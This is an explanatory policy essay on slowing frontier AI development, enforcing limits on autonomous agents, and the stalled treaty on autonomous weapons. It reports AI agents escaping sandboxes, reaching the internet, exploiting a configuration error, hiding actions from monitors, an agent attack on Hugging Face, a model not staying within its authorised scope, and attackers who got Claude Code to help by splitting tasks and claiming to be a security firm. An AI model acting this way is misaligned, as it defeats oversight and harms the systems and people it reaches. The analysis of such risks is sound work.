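|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Set the tasks, step in, judge the results | No |
| Claude leading research at Anthropic | Supervise | No, unless the supervision is nominal |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Supervise an agent that may choose its own questions | Largely by the goals test, and otherwise only if supervision fails |
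| Mechanize's automation of all work | Own the companies | Yes, if "all" includes supervision |

### What they have held back

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". A comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post about the letter on the blog thezvi, calls this fine but a little vague. It suggests more concrete uses for the time, such as developing much better methods for seeing what happens inside a model and giving independent auditors practice at inspecting AI companies.

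Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

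He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

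The companies had already delayed some work by then, and they have delayed more since.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful actions) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
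| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in late September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The shelved release is the most relevant to autonomy. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The case for semi-autonomous agents depends on that ability. But a company that shelves a release can still use the model internally, and OpenAI's agents did their damage in July during an internal test. Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it but does much less to prevent it from escaping the company's own computers.

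Stopping training addresses the danger more directly, and OpenAI's autumn pause had some benefit. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had separately found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not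 verified the fixes.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that besides the earlier two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company tightened its security throughout August, but in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, so OpenAI had to pause again.

OpenAI also found that when it restricted work on one model, its researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to others. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the next week, the computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the power used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. This implies that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter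 of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of a slower pace must also settle how companies should use the computing power that a restriction frees. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of it to safety research and to publish nearly everything that share produced. This would make it easier to catch a company that secretly used the freed power to make its models more capable.

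### Does stopping alone prevent anything?

Companies most often justify continuing by pointing to their rivals. They say a developer that stops alone loses its position while everyone else continues, so the dangerous system arrives at about the same time from a less careful company. In June, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic asked for a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or temporarily pause together and verify that the others were doing so. Mechanize's founders go further in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), arguing that full automation is coming whatever any one group decides, so people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

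Whether this argument works depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose three laboratories each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a fourth, more careful one has a 5% chance. Suppose the fourth then stops.

| Where the danger comes from | Risk if all four carry on | Risk if the careful one stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory's agents can cause a disaster, independently of the others | 31% | 27% |
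| Only the first laboratory to reach some level of ability matters, and each is equally likely to be first | 9% | 10% |

Stopping helps in the top row because one fewer company could have an accident. It hurts in the bottom row because a careless company is now certain to get there first. The gain in the top row is also fragile. If the remaining three became slightly more reckless without a careful rival to compare themselves with, and each company's risk rose from 10% to 11.5%, the total would be back at 31%.

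Both rows describe real worries. The July attack and the September escape belong in the top row because each began inside one company, which could have prevented it by not running the agents. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first belongs in the bottom row. The claim that a company prevents nothing by stopping alone is therefore false for accidents in its own laboratory, but more plausible for a race in which the winner shapes everything afterwards.

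In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

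This makes some sense, because a company with a lead can use part of it to work on safety without letting a competitor overtake it. But if every company adopted the same rule, it could bind at most one of them at a time, and it would bind none in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

Anthropic's actions that year only partly fit the argument. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is consistent with the new policy, since Anthropic had a lead to give up, and it shows that delay has a real downside. Yet the company kept releasing models through the autumn, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that reports these figures, notes that index funds had to buy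 the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. OpenAI paused too. It wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, but it still began releasing Astra in September.

These delays involved only two companies, and none lasted longer than about four months. They show that a leading company can survive a short pause, which seems to contradict the strongest versions of the competition argument. But the argument is strongest for a stop of several years, and these delays were too short to show whether a company would survive one.

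One company's restraint can also influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says rivals adopt Anthropic's safer practices when recruits cite them as a reason for joining. The evaluators are one example of this influence, since Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting them and OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than a halt. Even so, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither company is giving them the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

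### How slow is slower?

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law on the most advanced models that would, among other things, require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days as an experiment, exempting safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the level of ability he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because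 researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, and OpenAI's figures for August suggest they would.

Outsiders also have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did delay something. But the disclosure doesn't show whether the work done during the delay was enough, and Anthropic decides that for itself.

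Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that rivals matter but draws a different conclusion. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If the talks failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Because the pause is meant to start negotiations, it could be worthwhile even if other companies did not follow.

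### Those who want no slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security. His example is some evidence against the competition argument, because Meta delayed its model without waiting for anyone else. It is also weak support for leaving the decision to each company, since the risk to everyone depends on the least careful one, and Meta was among the companies whose agents broke into others' systems.

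Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that his administration does not want to lose its edge over China. That is a serious reason against a long pause by America alone, but a much weaker one against a two- or three-month wait for each model. Amodei would also protect America's lead by restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

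David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Sacks's complaint that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits while the makers of small custom models can't. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A law limited to the most advanced models would avoid most of that problem, but it would not cover small models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

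### Slower, with no final stop

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on competition, so the other two would apply even if every company and country agreed to a pause they could verify. The blogger thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his position depends on competition.

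OpenAI has come somewhat closer to naming a limit. On the same day as Amodei's essay, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". That concedes a central point to opponents of full autonomy, who argue that building good intentions into a machine is no substitute for control over it. But the proposal would still let companies cross each threshold once they had proved their safeguards.

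Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call that day for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Taken literally, the principle would permanently rule out any agent not under effective human control. He has not said which systems Google would refuse to build because of it. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic go further than these executives and want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

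## Who could enforce a ban?

A company's promise to keep people in charge binds nobody else, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would need someone to enforce it. The main practical objection to a ban is that such agents are too easy to build. Mitchell and colleagues give sample code for each of their five levels of autonomy. The code for a fully autonomous agent consists of two commands, one that creates a program from the user's request and one that runs it. Any model that can write software can create the program, and any computer can run it.

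A useful scaffold needs a little more, but a competent programmer can write a basic one in an afternoon. Most people don't need to, because others have published scaffolds that anyone may copy.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed in a goal, GPT-4 broke it into smaller tasks, and AutoGPT kept calling the model to work through them. It often got stuck repeating the same task, and each step cost money. Someone soon used it to make ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, and no law or company stopped them. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about people on Twitter, but it did no harm because the model behind it was weak.

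The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. By early March 2026, GitHub users had made 47,700 copies of its code. Large companies including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI followed with their own personal agents, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*. OpenAI's version runs around the clock on the company's servers.

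*OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) explains why OpenClaw is not tied to any one model. A program called the Gateway, which stays on the user's device, keeps the memory and preferences and manages the connections to email and calendars. It sends the relevant information to whichever model the user has chosen, and the user can change models with a one-line command. This works because the scaffold and the model exchange only text, in formats that many developers share. *Run any agent on any model* (llmman) describes a free tool that connects eleven scaffolds to a model on the user's own machine. One of them is Anthropic's Claude Code, which can then run on a Chinese open-weight model that Anthropic does not control.

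TweakTown's *OpenClaw*, a hands-on review of the agent, compares the scaffold to a steering wheel and the model to the rest of the car. This somewhat understates the importance of scaffolds, since SWE-agent's designers improved a model's results by changing the commands it could use. But the comparison fits the history, because AutoGPT and OpenClaw use much the same loop and the models improved enormously between them. A ban aimed at scaffolds would therefore target the part that is easiest to replace.

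### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can cut off a user's access, but nobody can do that to someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If every developer of closed models refused to power agents that no human controls, a determined person could wait about four months and build one with an open-weight model of similar ability.

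Individuals are usually further behind than that. Some of the largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters and need about 500 gigabytes of memory even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. Few home computers have close to that much, so most people must rent a server or settle for a smaller model. *Deploy OpenClaw with a Private Local LLM on GPU Cloud* (Mills, 2026), a guide from a small cloud company, uses a model with 14 billion parameters, which would need about 7 gigabytes at the same compression. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* gives similar instructions for people with their own hardware.

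A four-month delay is useful if people use the time. For example, if a developer finds that its new model can break into a common kind of server, the developer can tell the server's makers. They then have a few months to fix the weakness before attackers can exploit it with a model nobody can switch off.

The best time to control an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. A regulator could require the developer to remove the model's refusals, as some users will, and then test whether it can break into well-defended computers or copy itself to them. Few organisations can afford to train models this strong, so the regulator would not have many to watch. But several of the leading ones are in China, and neither the US nor the EU could easily stop them from publishing.

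### What each enforcer can see

The other possible enforcers each see part of what an agent does.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | How people get round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Requests to the model | A single answer, or the whole account | Splitting a job into harmless-looking parts, or changing models |
| Cloud company | Who pays, and how much computing they use | The rented machine | Another host, or a computer at home |
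| Chipmaker | Large orders | Sales of advanced chips | Chips already sold |
| Bank or card network | Payments and the account holder | A payment, or the account | Cryptocurrency |
| Website | Visits, and how each visitor identifies itself | Access to the site | Posing as a person |
| Company running the agent | Tasks, permissions and results | Nearly everything the agent does | Keeping quiet about a failure |
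| State | What companies report and inspectors find | Sales, and the company itself | Moving abroad, or staying anonymous |

Only the company running the agent can normally see whether a person keeps effective control over it. A model developer may see a request to pay an invoice without knowing whether a clerk has approved it, and the bank sees only the payment. Outsiders can enforce rules about particular actions much more easily than a rule about control.

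Developers catch some misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into small tasks and told the model that it was working for a security firm. Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it identified them. Xataka reports that Anthropic also stopped customers from running OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions, but those customers could switch to another model.

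Cloud companies know less about what an agent does, partly because of sensible security measures. Mills shows customers how to make both the agent and its model unreachable from outside the rented machine, which is worth doing because OpenClaw at one point had 42,000 installations exposed to the internet. But this leaves the host with little information beyond the bill. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities, which would help investigators find an agent's owner afterwards without reading the customer's data.

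Tracking chip sales works well for detecting the training of powerful models but poorly for detecting agents. California's law on advanced models covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The graphics card in Mills's guide performs roughly 10^14 operations a second, so it would need over 30,000 years to reach that threshold, but it can run an agent today.

Websites have a similar problem with agents that use a person's browser and password. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary customer using Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's access. Visa introduced a scheme that year in which approved agents identify themselves to shops with a digital signature. This helps approved agents get in, but an agent without a signature can still pretend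 to be a person. To keep it out, a site would have to make every visitor prove that they are human, and everyone would lose some privacy. Even then, a human accomplice could pass the check for the agent.

Banks have an easier job because they can enforce a spending cap even when an agent's operator is careless or dishonest, at least while the agent depends on a bank.

### Banks as operators of agents

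Banks also run agents themselves, and they already answer to supervisors who can inspect them. On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published final guidance on AI. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of oversight should depend on the task's importance and risk, the agent's autonomy and complexity, and how far people can explain the agent's behaviour.

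The FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms that agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. A manager can assume that a new clerk told to clear a backlog of complaints won't delete them, but the manager of an agent has to forbid deletion or remove the agent's ability to do so.

Triggers are hard to write well. If a bank's agent needs approval for any payment above £10,000, it can make twelve payments of £9,000 without asking anyone, so the trigger also has to cover the running total. The FSB warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank would then have to review its triggers whenever it connected the agent to something new. Triggers also have to be rare enough for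 staff to read each request properly, or approval fatigue will make them useless.

These practices are not law, and FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation report published that June, states that the board's decisions are not binding. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the board did not write the draft to address risks from the most advanced models, though some of the practices would help. GFMA (2026), the trade association for global financial markets, asked the board not to let regulators turn the practices into prescriptive rules. It had some reason to worry, since the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected them to influence how national supervisors treat banks. A bank will have to set triggers if its supervisor starts asking to see them.

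Insurers could play a similar role for companies that have no supervisor. An insurer can refuse to cover an agent that lacks a spending cap or a tested way to stop it. It can also refuse to cover agents at all, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A company without cover can still run its agents unless the law requires insurance, as it does for cars.

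### The laws on AI developers

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most agents. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

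Under the Act, developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission may consider a model's level of autonomy when it decides which models belong in that class, so more autonomy can bring more duties, but no level of it is illegal. The Commission could still use its power to withdraw a model whose developer had failed to deal with a serious risk of losing control. It would have to prove the failure, which is harder than showing that a developer broke a fixed limit. Recalling an open-weight model would not retrieve the copies people already had.

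California's law has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in that group.

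New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred those developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois's law on frontier developers also requires independent audits.

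None of these laws limits how autonomous an agent may be. The reports and audits they require could make a later ban easier to enforce, because regulators would already know which companies had the strongest models and how often their agents escaped. But the laws cover the makers of models. The foundation that now looks after OpenClaw doesn't train any models, so it has no duties under the rules on advanced models, and neither does someone who runs OpenClaw at home.

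China has acted more directly against OpenClaw, though only where the state is the employer or has close control. In March 2026 the authorities restricted its use by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns. The same month, people queued in Shenzhen to have it installed, according to Xataka, and several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it.

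### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, the day he read out the AI Security Institute's warning, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
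- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first principle comes close to a ban on agents without effective human control. The second and third resemble what the American state laws already require. The fourth would be very hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of a powerful model, but the announcement doesn't mention open-weight models.

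The proposal names no enforcer. The G20 has no inspectors, its declarations aren't legally binding, and its members decide by consensus. It is a better place for this agreement than most because it includes both the United States and China, where nearly all the strongest models come from, but either country could block the agreement.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. They could matter more than the principles, because an insurer or a national regulator could adopt a technical standard, such as a maximum time for stopping an agent, without waiting for a treaty. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will be about eight times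 as long by then. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told the committee the world couldn't wait that long.

### Building, deploying or running

A law could ban building agents that no human controls, ban using them, or allow them but impose duties on whoever runs them. Operators would have to identify themselves, limit what the agent can spend and access, keep a working way to stop it, and pay for the harm it does.

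| Rule | Against a large company | Against an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building | Workable for training new models, with inspectors | Practically impossible |
| Ban on deploying | Workable for products, weak for internal use | Mostly after harm has happened |
| Duty on whoever runs the agent | Workable, including for internal tests | Workable for people who can be identified |

A ban on building fully autonomous agents is hard to apply because the same software can be semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, depending on its setup and supervision. An OpenClaw agent with a £50 spending cap and an attentive owner is semi-autonomous. If it has a cryptocurrency wallet and its owner disappears, it becomes fully autonomous, although nobody has built anything new. A ban makes more sense for training runs, which need thousands of chips, take months and involve many employees who could report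 a violation.

A ban on deploying fully autonomous agents would fit the way governments regulate medicines and aircraft, which need approval before they reach the public. If a large company broke the ban, its customers, competitors and staff could be witnesses. But unless the ban counted internal tests as deployment, it would have allowed the runs that ended in the attack on Hugging Face.

A duty on whoever runs the agent would have covered those runs, because OpenAI was the operator from the first one. To check compliance, an inspector could pick a running agent at random, ask the company to stop it, and time how long that takes. The company would also have to show who is responsible for the agent and what its limits are. Large companies have offices, bank accounts and reputations, so a regulator can find and penalize them. But a fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what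 the company gains by breaking the rule, and $1 million probably isn't.

Individuals are harder to regulate, but most of the harm they do with agents will probably come from carelessness, and regulators can reduce that by setting rules for the people who publish scaffolds. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's library and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. OpenClaw 2.0, which came out in August 2026, still leaves its sandbox off unless the user turns it on. Most people never change the settings, so a rule that scaffolds must come with the sandbox on and a spending cap in place would protect them. Someone could still copy the code and remove both protections.

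That leaves people who want an agent nobody controls. A ban won't stop all of them, but it can still reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a million people would run such agents if the law allowed it, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale escape. An escape is then almost certain. If 99% of them obey a ban, 10,000 remain, and the chance falls to about 10%. Laws against writing computer viruses are also worth having, even though some people break them.

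If each agent is more dangerous, so that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an escape, the same 10,000 lawbreakers make an escape almost certain again, and the ban achieves very little. The objection that nobody could enforce a ban is weak while agents run at home can do only limited damage, but it grows stronger as open-weight models improve. Once those agents are dangerous enough, rules for the people running them come too late, and governments would have to stop developers from publishing the most capable weights. Those developers are few and identifiable, but a national law would reach only the ones within its borders.

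## What does the campaign against autonomous weapons teach?

A national ban on fully autonomous agents would apply only in that country, so its supporters would eventually need an international agreement. Campaigners have sought one since 2012 for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They have won over most governments but still have no treaty.

### From a report to a UN deadline

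In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. It distinguished three kinds of weapon: those with a human "in the loop", which attack only on command; those with a human "on the loop", who can override them; and those with nobody in the loop. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter, so the campaign rejected nominal oversight from the start.

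A few days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban any weapons. Article 36, a British group, proposed the stricter phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats have argued about the two phrases ever since.

A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Later that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then in a formal group.

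In 2019 the members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. They affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, so they deliberately excluded civilian machines.

At the next big conference, in 2021, the members agreed only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Treaty supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

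The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons got 164 votes in committee in November 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. Similar resolutions got 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Support is broad, but these resolutions are not binding, and Russia voted against the first one.

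### What the 2026 conference agreed

At the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, members gave themselves two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The expert group may recommend that this instrument be a binding protocol, but no country has to accept the recommendation. Some newspapers, including ABC Color in *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), wrongly reported that the countries had opened formal negotiations. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

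*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened in stages. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but wire reports describe the same result.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to restate and clarify existing law |
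| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, and leave its legal force open |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose, and that the American delegation wanted a text everyone could sign but would not commit to binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays that report, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of a new binding law, though it describes European states in general as supporting or open to a protocol. China and Iran were also open to one.

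Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold objects that the new mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards one. Both are right, because the members can still agree on a treaty in 2028, but only if Russia changes its mind. Guterres' deadline will pass without one, and he leaves office at the end of the year.

### Why there is still no ban

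The most obvious reason is that any of the 128 members can veto a decision, on procedure as well as substance. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, because the members had agreed to hold only a shortened meeting.

The Convention offers a partial way round this. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, points out that a majority of members, currently 65, can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, though that is not the same as asking for a conference. The Convention also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the Convention itself, by consensus, so a majority could probably start negotiations but not complete them.

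Governments also disagree about what a ban would cover. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That description probably covers the automatic guns on warships, which few navies would give up. In a 2018 paper, China proposed a much narrower definition with five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would be easy to accept but change almost nothing.

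The argument over control has the same difficulty. The members could agree on "control" as long as the text did not say what the person had to do. According to ThePrint, the draft asks for "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase that combines the American wording with the campaigners'. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that at talks in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow this kind of control, and others complained that the draft had lost earlier wording on predictability and reliability. In September the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine.

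Autonomy also gives a military advantage, which has grown during the talks. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself doesn't need the link. Many drones in Ukraine now use AI to take over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A government that gave up this ability would want proof that its enemy had too. Proof is hard to get, because a wrecked drone looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose its target, and a software update can change which one chooses.

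This also makes it hard to say whether what campaigners wanted to prevent has already happened. A UN panel on Libya wrote in 2021 that forces there had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anyone this way. In August 2026 experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists say armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflict zones, though not widely. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack.

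### Two bans that partly worked

The need for consensus didn't prevent the members from adopting a protocol in October 1995 that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering a portable one for sale and the United States was developing others, but no army relied on them. The ban was also narrow, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident.

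Landmines were much harder to ban, because armies around the world had used them for decades. In 1996 the Convention's members agreed only to tighter rules. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty 14 months later, in December 1997. More than 160 countries have joined, and far fewer countries now make mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025, five countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, began to withdraw because they feared an invasion.

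| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the talks | Almost none | Worldwide | Limited, but growing during the talks |
| What identifies the weapon | What it is designed to do | How it is built | How it operates at that moment |
| Military value | Small | Moderate | High, and rising |
| Where states agreed | Inside the Convention | Outside it | Nowhere yet |

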